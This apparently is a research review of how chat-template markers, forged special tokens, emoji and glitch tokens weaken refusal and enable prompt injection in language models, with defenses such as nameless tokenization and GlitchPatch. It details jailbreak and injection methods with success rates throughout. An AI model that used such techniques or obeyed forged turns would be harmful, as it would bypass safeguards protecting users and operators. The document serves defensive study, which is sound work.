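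## How far does refusal depend on the chat template's role markers?

The extra space undid Vicuna's refusals only when it came at the very end of the template, just before the reply. That position may matter so much because safety training examples normally have the same markers between the request and the reply, whatever the request is about. The model generates the first word of its reply at the last of these markers, so its refusals could come to depend on them and might weaken when they are missing or different.

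An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that fixed text can become a cue for refusal even when its meaning has nothing to do with refusing. The researchers trained models on replies that explained why requests were harmful. The models refused more harmless requests if each training reply began with "Thank you for asking!" than if the phrase was left out. The comparison with chat templates is loose, because template markers also come before every helpful answer and so can't signal a refusal by themselves. They could still be where the model collects the information it needs to decide whether to refuse.

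### Where the decision to refuse forms

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They studied the part of the template between the user's message and the reply. The markers before the message can't hold information about it, because these models process each token using only that token and the ones before it.

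The first analysis compared attention at the last position of the prompt for harmful and harmless requests of the same length. In Llama 3 8B, the average share of attention on the request was 0.05 lower for harmful requests, and the share on the closing template was 0.045 higher. In Llama 2, the share on the request was 0.178 lower, but the share on the closing template was only 0.025 higher. Most of the rest went to the first token, which attention heads often attend to when they are not retrieving anything.

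A model may not use everything it attends to, so the researchers tested this with activation patching. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information that its attention heads read from one region with information from a harmless request. They used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to comply. The estimate rose sharply when they replaced information from the closing template in a small number of heads. In most models, it changed much less when they replaced information from the request.

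The models may still have used the request, because the template positions already held information from it, and replacing the request's own activations appears to have left that information in place. The experiment shows which positions the model draws on when it begins its reply, but it does not show that the wording of the markers matters.

Leong and colleagues then kept the replacement in the template in place while the models wrote full replies to harmful requests. The text of the requests stayed the same, but the models complied about as often as, or more often than, they did under three established jailbreaks. Some replies opened with a remark that apparently came from the harmless prompt, such as an announcement of a simple maths problem, and then answered the original request. The models could evidently still process the request without the signal to refuse it.

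*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) also found that removing the closing markers greatly reduced refusals. It distinguishes a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the template clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. To check that the signals differ, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal generally left it at "No".

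The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because a signal that favours negative words would also produce it. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a push towards refusal would not cause it. If the distinction is right, the probes that Leong and colleagues trained at template positions may have detected refusal rather than harmfulness, because the models refuse most of the harmful requests they used.

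Either way, a model that makes its decision before the reply begins might benefit from checking again as it writes. Leong and colleagues used a probe from the template to monitor each new token of the reply. For an activation x and the probe's direction d, they applied this rule:

if x · d > λ, replace x with x + αd

The threshold λ determines when the rule intervenes, and α sets how strongly. The rule strengthens the signal whenever the reply looks harmful, which can make the model stop and refuse. The table shows how often three jailbreaks succeeded without and with the rule.

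| Jailbreak | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, a fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG, computer-generated strings | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| PAIR, repeated rewording by another model | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

These are large improvements, but the study does not report whether the rule also made the models refuse harmless requests. Leong and colleagues caution that other models may not depend on the template in the same way.

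In one of their smaller tests, they gave Gemma 2 2B a harmful and a harmless prompt that both ended in a quotation mark. Activations at the quotation mark influenced refusal much as those in the template did, as if the mark had extended the template. A single pair of prompts can't establish a general effect, but the result suggests one way that punctuation near the end of a message could affect refusal.

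### Removing or replacing the template

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs its own markers to refuse. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench with the markers left out and with another model's markers in their place. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer, according to the classifier Llama Guard 2. ChatML is a template from OpenAI, and Vicuna's template uses plain role labels.

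| Model | Own template | No markers | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (own) |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | not tested | 77.7% |

Removing the markers weakened refusal in every model. The size of the effect depends on the judge: Vicuna's rate without markers was 90.6% under phrase matching but 40.4% under another judge. Many of its replies were apparently neither refusals nor harmful, perhaps because the model continued the user's text instead of answering it.

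Replacing the markers had a much smaller effect on three of the models. Llama 3 refused almost as reliably with either foreign template as with its own, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers than usual. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer between templates. For these models, a recognisable boundary between request and reply seems to matter more than the exact tokens that mark it. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that fluent answers to character-level prompts persisted when plain labels replaced the template, but not when there were no labels at all. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are clear exceptions to the transfer of safety training between templates.

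Removing the template can also make a known jailbreak far more effective. GPTFuzzer, which generates jailbreak prompts automatically, got harmful answers from Llama 2 for 7.3% of requests with the normal template and 83.3% without markers.

Jiang and colleagues tried to repair Vicuna by training it on examples with altered templates and prefilled replies. After five passes through the data, the rate of harmful answers fell from 40.4% to 2.6% for prompts without role markers, but only from 37.9% to 33.3% for prompts with ChatML markers. After 20 passes, both rates were zero. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation rated out of 10, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The test examples were altered in the same ways as the training examples, so the results don't show whether Vicuna would refuse reliably in a new format.

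Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular use can weaken its refusals, even if the new data is harmless. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the choice of prompt template affects how much of its original safety training the model retains.

Users of an ordinary chat product can't remove the template, because the server adds it, but on many systems they can add their own markers.

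### How typed text becomes a role marker

Before a tokenizer applies its merge rules, it usually checks the text against a table of special tokens and replaces each match with a reserved number. Most software encodes the template and the user's message with the same function, so a marker that a user typed gets the same number as one that the server wrote. Web pages and files that an AI agent reads can also contain these markers, so attackers can use forged ones for prompt injection.

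Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, measured how many models let text in a user's message produce the chat template's special tokens. Of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, they tested the 256 that they could load and that had a chat template with special tokens. All 256 let user text produce at least one of those tokens. They included a model from Mistral AI, although that company describes a tokenizer whose control tokens no typed string can produce. The audit used the tokenizer files on the hub, which may behave differently from Mistral's own software.

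The usual advice is to turn on a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in the text as ordinary characters. All 256 tokenizers have this setting, but it failed to protect 56.6% of them. It covers only tokens that developers have labelled as special, and 56.2% of the models have at least one marker without that label. Most of the exposed markers surround tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning, which agents depend on. The failure rate was 84.7% for the 59 Qwen models and zero for the models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

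Yang and colleagues propose an encoding that makes forgery impossible for anyone who can supply only text:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty its table of special tokens. The copy keeps the same vocabulary and merge rules, but no string can lead it to a special token.
2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders where the messages belong.
3. Find the markers that the template itself wrote and insert their reserved numbers directly.
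4. Encode everything else, including the user's message, with the copied tokenizer.

The special tokens are called "nameless" because they keep their numbers and their meanings for the model but no longer have a spelling. The guarantee is that no encoded message can contain a special token. Formally, E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t, where E is the message encoder and C is the set of special tokens.

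Other methods change the message instead. Suppose a tokenizer has a special token, spelled `[END]`, that ends a turn, and a user asks "What does [END] mean?"

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Standard encoding | "What does", the token that ends the turn, "mean?" |
| Stripping | "What does mean?" |
| Masking | "What does", a placeholder, "mean?" |
| Escaping | The whole question, with lookalike characters in the marker |
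| Nameless tokenization | The whole question, with the marker in ordinary tokens |

### The token and its appearance

The new encoding also lets researchers compare the same marker text with and without the special tokens. Yang and colleagues gave five models simple tasks, such as labelling a review as positive or negative, and added to the material an instruction to print a particular code. In one condition, the instruction had no marker in front of it. In the others, it followed a forged sequence that closed the user's turn, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn. The sequence reached the model either as ordinary text or with special tokens. The table shows how often each model printed the code.

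| Model | No marker | Ordinary text | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% |

On average, the readable text of the forged turn added 30.4 percentage points, and the special tokens added only another 7.1. Misspelt markers, which could not produce special tokens, worked as well as correctly spelt ones encoded as ordinary tokens, at 93.0%. The models evidently responded to text that resembled a boundary between turns. The 30.4 points also include any effect of the role names and made-up reply in the forged text.

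The small average increase from special tokens is also misleading. Four of the models already followed at least 98% of the instructions when the forged turn was ordinary text, so special tokens could hardly raise their rates. Nearly all of the 7.1 points came from Ministral, the only model with room for a large increase. A second instruction, worded as a security check, had the same limitation, with averages of 85.0% with no marker, 92.0% with ordinary text and 90.8% with special tokens.

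The results differed in a harder test, where the researchers added a warning to the system prompt that the user's message was data to process and that the model should ignore any instructions in it.

| Model, with the warning | No marker | Ordinary text | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
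| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 33.6% | 43.4% | 69.9% |

Here special tokens added about 27 points and the readable text about 10, but the results varied widely between models. In Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but almost none that followed a forged turn with special tokens. It protected Gemma against nearly all instructions, with or without a forged turn, but did not protect GPT-OSS at all. In Qwen, a forged turn of either kind was less effective than no marker.

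Special tokens mattered even more when the instructions were in a forged tool result. Only Ministral and Qwen have a tool role in their templates, and Ministral ignored nearly all of these instructions. Without the warning, Qwen followed 66.2% of them when the role markers were special tokens and 14.5% when the same markers were ordinary text. With the warning, the rates were 53.4% and 0.7%.

The harmless code makes the conditions easy to compare, but the experiment therefore did not measure refusal. It shows that a special token can give text more authority than the same characters do. A model could treat a forged turn as authoritative and still refuse a harmful request inside it, as it would if the user had made the request normally.

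### How models infer who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a passage mainly from how it sounds, which would explain the power of ordinary text. To measure this, they put the same passages of web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

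The researchers applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. With the correct markers, the probes assigned the reasoning passage an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This probability was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user-message markers. In that last case, the probes assigned only a 2% probability that the passage came from a user.

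They found the same pattern in 200 real conversations and four models. The probes still assigned users' messages inside tool markers an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, depending on the model, and at most 20% of being tool output. Plain statements about the source also affected the probes' ratings. The researchers framed one instruction in 212 ways, 24% of which said that it came from the user. These framings accounted for all of the top 5% in the probes' ratings of how much the instruction resembled user text.

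The ratings also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent follow a planted instruction, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-rated group to 70% in the highest-rated. This is a correlation, so some other feature of the framings could have affected both the ratings and the agent's response.

With the warning, identical text influenced Llama and Ministral much more with special tokens than without them. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it is therefore too strong as a general rule. The probes covered other models, and the one model in both studies, GPT-OSS 20B, can't show which account is right because it followed nearly every planted instruction in the marker experiment, whatever came before the instruction. Models may well differ in how much weight they give to markers and to style.

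### What blocking special tokens leaves

Ordinary text can imitate a boundary, so blocking only special tokens can't stop every forged turn. The table compares the methods without the warning. The first three columns of figures show how often models followed the planted instruction, and the last shows how often they correctly copied, identified, counted or replaced markers in text.

| Method | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Tasks about markers |
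|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

Nameless tokenization preserves the user's text best and works best against forged tool results. It also barely affects ordinary use, averaging 88.9% accuracy on the main tasks compared with 89.1% for standard encoding. Stripping stops more forged user turns because it removes the readable marker as well as the token. With the warning in place, stripping lowered Ministral's rate to 0.7%, compared with 23.3% for nameless tokenization.

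Every method made forged system turns more successful on average. Yang and colleagues point out that without the special tokens, the instruction stays inside the user's real turn, where some models are more likely to follow it. Under nameless tokenization, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% for Llama but fell from 100% to 71.3% for Qwen. Nameless tokenization guarantees that the characters arrive unchanged and that none of them becomes a special token, but not that the response will be safer. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also report in *MetaBreak* that ordinary tokens can partly replace blocked special tokens if they have similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

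Training can address the part of the problem that the tokenizer can't. Yang and colleagues tested two methods that train a model to represent instructions and data differently. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a signal to each token showing which part of the input it belongs to. ASIDE gives instructions and data separate embeddings. They compared three versions of the same base model. In each pair, standard encoding comes first and nameless tokenization second.

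| Training | Accuracy on normal tasks | Forged user turn | Forged system turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 86.1% → 86.1% | 61.1% → 60.8% | 98.0% → 66.6% |
| ISE | 85.1% → 85.5% | 26.0% → 2.0% | 20.6% → 63.2% |
| ASIDE | 74.7% → 74.7% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly every attack, including misspelt markers and instructions with no marker, but it lowered accuracy on normal tasks by 11.4 percentage points compared with the model without separation. ISE lowered accuracy by only about one point. Combining ISE with nameless tokenization stopped nearly all forged user turns but tripled the success of forged system turns, so protections that help separately can interfere with each other.

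## Do emoji and rare tokens escape safety training?

A user can put unusual tokens into a message without forging a role marker, by typing emoji or strings that were rare in the training data. Both can weaken refusal. Models can usually interpret emoji, and much of the effect of emoji comes from wording and meaning. The best evidence that a token itself can weaken refusal comes from rare tokens, some of which mean almost nothing to the model.

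### How one emoji becomes several tokens

A byte-level tokenizer starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte value. It can use these to break any text into bytes, according to *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a paper on building a language model for Luganda. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, characters outside the basic Latin alphabet take several bytes each. Most emoji take at least four.

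The merge rules join these bytes into a single token only if the emoji was common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer. *When 😊 Turns Hostile* (Cui, Feng et al., 2025) ran 1,393 single-character emoji through the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which split more than 97% of them. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer turns the microbe emoji into three tokens. The first covers two bytes that many other emoji also begin with, and the others cover one byte each. The word "microbe" becomes "micro" and "be", so the emoji and the word share no tokens.

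Cui and colleagues take the splitting as a sign that emoji are rare in pretraining data. But an emoji can consist of several tokens and still be familiar to the model. The three tokens are the canonical tokenization of the microbe emoji, so the model received the same three whenever that emoji appeared in its training text. This isn't true of a word that someone has deliberately split in an unusual way.

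### Harmful requests rewritten with emoji

Cui and colleagues used a language model to rewrite all 520 AdvBench requests with emoji, and people then corrected any rewrites that had changed the meaning. Some emoji replaced sensitive words, and decorative emoji at the start made the request look like a game, a riddle or a story.

The researchers also made two control versions, one with the emoji turned into words and one with the emoji deleted. A harmless request shows the difference:

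- **Plain request:** "Explain how to bake a birthday cake."
- **With emoji:** a party emoji, then "outline how a" (cook emoji) "can make a" (cake emoji)
- **Emoji turned into words:** "Party: outline how a cook can make a birthday cake."
- **Emoji deleted:** "outline how a can make a"

GPT-4o rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with a rating of 5.

| Model | Plain request | Emoji deleted | Emoji turned into words | With emoji |
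|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 15.5% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 21.9% | 55.2% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 24.6% | 42.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 16.1% | 16.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 32.5% | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Average | 1.5% | 18.7% | 25.3% | 50.1% |

On average, the rate was about 49 percentage points higher for the emoji requests than for the plain ones. Nearly half of that increase remained when the researchers replaced the emoji with words, so that part came from the new wording. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the wording accounts for 47.5 of the 57.5 points. Emoji had a much larger effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.

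The researchers also told the models to answer directly and briefly, because the models otherwise tended to write long explanations of the emoji. This instruction alone might reduce refusals, so the comparison with plain requests is fair only if those requests included it too.

### Missing words and playful decoration

The emoji and word versions differ by about 25 points on average. This could be because emoji have unusual tokens, or because emoji are vaguer, since an emoji only hints at a word that the other version states.

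The results with the emoji deleted give some support to vagueness as an explanation. These prompts contain no unusual tokens and often make little sense, yet their average harm rating was higher than with words in place of the emoji in six of the seven models, though in one by only 0.01. In GPT-4, for example, the average was 2.73 with the emoji deleted and 1.77 with words. Leaving out a sensitive word can apparently weaken refusal whether or not an emoji replaces it. The high ratings for these incomplete requests also suggest that the judge sometimes gave a 5 to a response that was harmful but did not answer the original request.

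In a further test with 50 requests, Cui and colleagues removed either the emoji that replaced sensitive words or the decorative emoji. Putting the sensitive words back lowered the average rate from 51% to 33%, while removing the decorations lowered it only to 47%. In Llama 3, putting the words back lowered the rate from 28% to zero, and removing the decorations made no difference.

A playful tone therefore seems to matter less than the missing words. Cui and colleagues argue that the decorations still have an effect, because the rate was higher with only decorations than with every emoji turned into words. This is true for GPT-4o (40% compared with 14%), but the rate was lower for Qwen2.5 72B (10% compared with 30%). Each model's two rates also come from different sets of requests, so the comparison is rough.

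The emoji requests also worked in other languages. When the researchers translated the words around the emoji, the average rate was 48% in French, 44% in Spanish, 43% in Chinese and 36% in Russian. This suggests that the emoji kept their meaning in each language, but there were no plain requests in the same languages for comparison, so we can't tell how much the emoji contributed. Adding emoji to requests that already used one of three established jailbreaks raised the rate by 2 to 30 points in all 21 combinations of model and jailbreak.

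*Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Gopinadh and Hussain, 2026), a smaller study, found much weaker effects. It tested four open models on 50 emoji requests. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B produced restricted content for 10% of them, Llama 3 8B for 6% and Qwen 2 7B for none. Between 30% and 50% of each model's replies were ambiguous, often because the model had interpreted the emoji as harmless. A later version of the study, *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026), suggests that Qwen treated the requests as unclear rather than recognising the harm in them.

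Neither version tested the same requests in plain words, so the results don't show whether emoji weakened refusal. The reported differences between models are also doubtful. The study reports a chi-square statistic of 32.94, which would be highly significant, but its published counts give about 9.4, which could be due to chance.

Inserted emoji can also mislead the models that judge whether a response is harmful, as Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) found in *Emoji Attack*.

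### Recognising harm and refusing it

To find out whether models understood the emoji, Cui and colleagues replaced only the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests with emoji. They then asked four models whether the emoji expressed a harmful intent. The table compares the answers with the results of the main experiment.

| Model | Recognised the intent | Most harmful responses in the main experiment |
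|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 28.5% |

The models that recognised the intent most often also gave the most harmful responses. This makes sense if a model must understand the emoji to answer the request. Llama 3 may look safer here partly because it failed to recognise the intent more often. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two columns come from differently written requests.

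Recognising harm when asked about it is easier than noticing it while answering, because the question specifies what to look for. The test also has only harmful emoji messages, so a model that called every message harmful would score 100%. It would need harmless emoji messages too to measure how well models can tell the two apart.

Cui and colleagues next measured how the emoji changed the start of the reply. They compared the probability of a refusal's first token, y, after the plain request, x, and after the same request with emoji in place of its sensitive words, x′:

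change = log P(y | x′) − log P(y | x)

If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the change would be log(0.3 / 0.9), or about −1.1. All three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) became less likely to begin a refusal. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so rewording can't explain the drop, as it might in the main experiment. But the drop could still be due to the emoji's tokens, their vagueness, or both.

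A model that is less likely to refuse also may not give a harmful answer. In one example, Llama 3 began as if it would comply with a request for a social media post, but mostly repeated the request, including the emoji.

The researchers also plotted the model's last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. The plain and emoji requests formed separate groups, which the researchers interpret as a sign that emoji move a request outside the region where the model has learned to refuse. This adds little to the previous result, because the model computes the first token of its reply from those activations, so a change in that token already implies a change in the activations. Including harmless requests with emoji would have shown whether the model grouped requests by harm or just by the presence of emoji.

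Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift in activations occurs because an emoji and the corresponding word have different tokens. But "physician" and "doctor" may also share no tokens, as may a word and its French translation. A better test would change the emoji's tokens without changing the emoji. Llama 3's vocabulary has a token for every byte, so the microbe emoji could be given to the model as four single-byte tokens instead of the usual three tokens. If refusal depends on the tokens, it should change even though the meaning is the same.

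### Emoji in pretraining data

Finally, Cui and colleagues looked for a cause in the training text. They chose 61 emoji that appeared more than 20 times in their requests and searched for them in about 100,000 samples from C4, a public collection of web pages. They found 398 samples containing at least one, and asked GPT-4o whether each sample was toxic. About a third of the emoji appeared in toxic samples, on subjects such as gambling, fraud, illegal downloads and pornography. A money emoji appeared beside advice on trading cryptocurrency, and one of the decorative emoji often appeared in descriptions of games.

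These examples suggest how a model could learn what an emoji implies, and why decorating a request might make it seem like part of a game. They are evidence that context has an effect, since the model would learn these associations however the tokenizer split the emoji.

The evidence is thin, though. The 398 samples cover 61 emoji, an average of six or seven each, so a single toxic page can give an emoji a high rate. The researchers had also picked emoji that suited requests about hacking and fraud, and the words "money" and "credit card" probably appear on many of the same kinds of page. Because the search didn't include those words for comparison, it can't show that emoji have unusually toxic associations. It also doesn't explain why a link with crime would lead a model to help, when it could just as well make the model more cautious.

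### How a vocabulary entry goes untrained

Unlike most emoji, some rare tokens may hardly ever appear in a model's training text. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. Training adjusts a token's embedding, the vector that represents it as input, when the token appears in the text. The embeddings of these rare tokens therefore carry little information, and the model has not learned what to do with them.

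Rumbelow and Watkins discovered this problem by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They had grouped the embeddings of GPT models and were looking for the token closest to each group's centre. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to similar strings with evasions, insults or unrelated words, such as "dog" for "DevOnline".

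They then tested all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary and found 374 that the models had trouble repeating. They considered about 133 of these truly strange. The others were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards. The most active members posted so often that their usernames were common in the text used to build the tokenizer. Someone probably filtered out the forum's posts before training the model, because the posts were mostly numbers.

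*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a general method for finding under-trained tokens. It looks for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of untrained tokens, then checks each candidate by asking the model to repeat it. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. In Cohere's Command R, Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 untrained emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces. A vocabulary can therefore contain a token for an emoji while the model still receives that emoji split into several tokens. Land and Bartolo warned that under-trained tokens might help people get around safeguards, but they did not test this.

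*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) sped up the search by using the tendency of these embeddings to cluster. Its method was rarely wrong when it flagged a token, but it found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

### Replacing a glitch token without changing the text

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *GlitchPatch* that users have reported the same kind of problem in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested ten open models by asking each one to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it out and count its characters. They called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. The tasks come from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

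By this definition, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary is glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo's estimate for under-trained tokens. Models often miscount the letters in ordinary words, so a model can fail the third task on a token that isn't rare. Many of the glitch tokens in this study may therefore be well trained.

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer splits the text into smaller tokens. This fixed 37% of glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B. But other tokens can depend on the same rule. In Qwen's tokenizer, "rastructure" is a glitch token and also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure", so deleting its rule broke both. Across the vocabulary, the repair created more glitches than it removed.

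GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces glitch tokens in its output:

1. For each glitch token, list the sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text.
2. Estimate which sequences are most reliable, and test the best eight with repetition, spelling and counting tasks.
3. Score each one by the tasks it fixes, with a double penalty for tasks it breaks and a small penalty for extra length.
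4. Test the best sequence on new tasks, and add it to a list of replacements if it passes them all.
5. Whenever the glitch token appears in a user's message, send the model the replacement.

The score in the third step is

U = fixed / 12 − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (extra tokens / 8)

where 12 is the number of tasks. Suppose the model originally passed four tasks, and two sequences each add one token. A sequence that fixes seven tasks but breaks one scores 7/12 − 2/4 − 0.0025, or about 0.08. A sequence that fixes only five but breaks none scores about 0.41, so GlitchPatch prefers it.

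The repair fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and never changed a normal token. It can't fix glitch tokens that have no usable alternative spelling in the vocabulary, which make up 5% of those in Qwen3.8 27B. One model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, but after the repair it correctly described a library of icons.

### Whether glitch tokens weaken refusal

Tang and colleagues inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. An automated judge labeled each response as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. Before repair, 30.9% of Mistral 7B's responses were unsafe, compared with 22.1% for Qwen3.8 27B and 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, an average of 23.4%. Repairing the models with GlitchPatch lowered the average to 6.1%.

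The table compares GlitchPatch with three other repairs, all of which need access to the model's internals. The share of tokens fixed is an average over all ten models, and the share of unsafe responses is an average over the three models in the safety test.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 23.4% |
| *GlitchProber* (2024) | Activations, as the model runs | 24.6% | 21.2% |
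| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The glitch tokens' embeddings | 58.4% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens the model receives | 85.1% | 6.1% |

The study did not test the models on the same requests without glitch tokens. The models might have answered some of them anyway, so the 23.4% can't all be attributed to the tokens. This is a particular concern for Mistral 7B, which gave harmful answers to more than 20% of plainly worded requests in experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues.

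The repair is a better comparison because it changes the tokens but keeps every character of the request. The models always output the most probable next token, so their responses did not vary at random. The fall of 17.3 percentage points must therefore come from the change of tokens. Tang and colleagues chose the replacement tokens by how well models could repeat, spell and count them, without checking their effect on refusal. This makes the result more convincing than if they had searched for tokens that produced the desired behaviour.

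However, the repair both removes a glitch token and gives the model a non-canonical tokenization. Geh and colleagues found that non-canonical tokenizations tend to weaken refusal, so the new split is unlikely to explain the improvement. An experiment could rule out that explanation by splitting normal tokens in the same requests and checking that refusals do not increase.

Glitch tokens seem to disturb refusal more than understanding. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into harmless sentences and asked the same three models questions about the other words. The models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly before the repair and 89.3% after it. The sentences differed from those in the safety test, but the result suggests that a model can usually read the rest of a message that contains a glitch token, so it could still understand a harmful request that contains one.

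It is less clear how harmful the unsafe responses were. The researchers limited responses to 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words, which is enough for a model to begin complying but rarely enough for detailed instructions. Some might have turned into refusals or nonsense if they had continued. According to vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a tool that searches for adversarial prompts, glitch tokens can make a model produce random noise, which contains neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

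The results also don't establish that rarity makes these tokens harmful, because many of them may be well trained. It would help to compare tokens that a model can't repeat with tokens whose letters it only miscounts. If rarity is the cause, the first group should produce most of the unsafe responses. It is also unclear what the repairs restore. GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented more unsafe responses, so a model's ability to read a token does not fully determine whether it refuses.

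*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports a much larger effect, with unsafe responses falling from 96.36% to 2.87% after repair with GlitchEdit. Its starting rate is four times as high, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of requests, tokens and method of attack. The paper also found that glitch tokens from one model could cause unsafe responses in others, even those with different tokenizers. Token rarity doesn't easily explain this, because another tokenizer may split the same string into common pieces. Some strings may confuse models however they are split, or tokenizers built from similar web pages may share many rare entries.

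## Is the tokenizer the cause, or is it meaning, unfamiliar input or habit?

Tang and colleagues repaired glitch tokens without changing any characters in the request, and this still changed how often models refused, so tokens can matter by themselves. But most of the other changes described so far also altered the request's spelling, tone or surrounding text. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why refusal weakens, and each leads to different predictions.

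### Four explanations

- Token cues: safety training ties refusal to particular tokens, such as the usual token for a dangerous word. Splitting the same text differently should then weaken refusal, and changes that leave those tokens alone should not.
- Unfamiliar form: refusal fails on any kind of input that safety training did not cover, even if its tokens are common. A model that reads single bytes should have the same problem.
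- Changed meaning: the model takes the altered request to be vaguer, more playful or less harmful than the original. Refusal should weaken only when the model's own estimate of the harm falls.
- Pretraining habit: in the pretraining text, the altered characters usually came before something other than a refusal, such as a numbered list. The effect should depend on what usually follows them, and some changes could even make refusal more likely.

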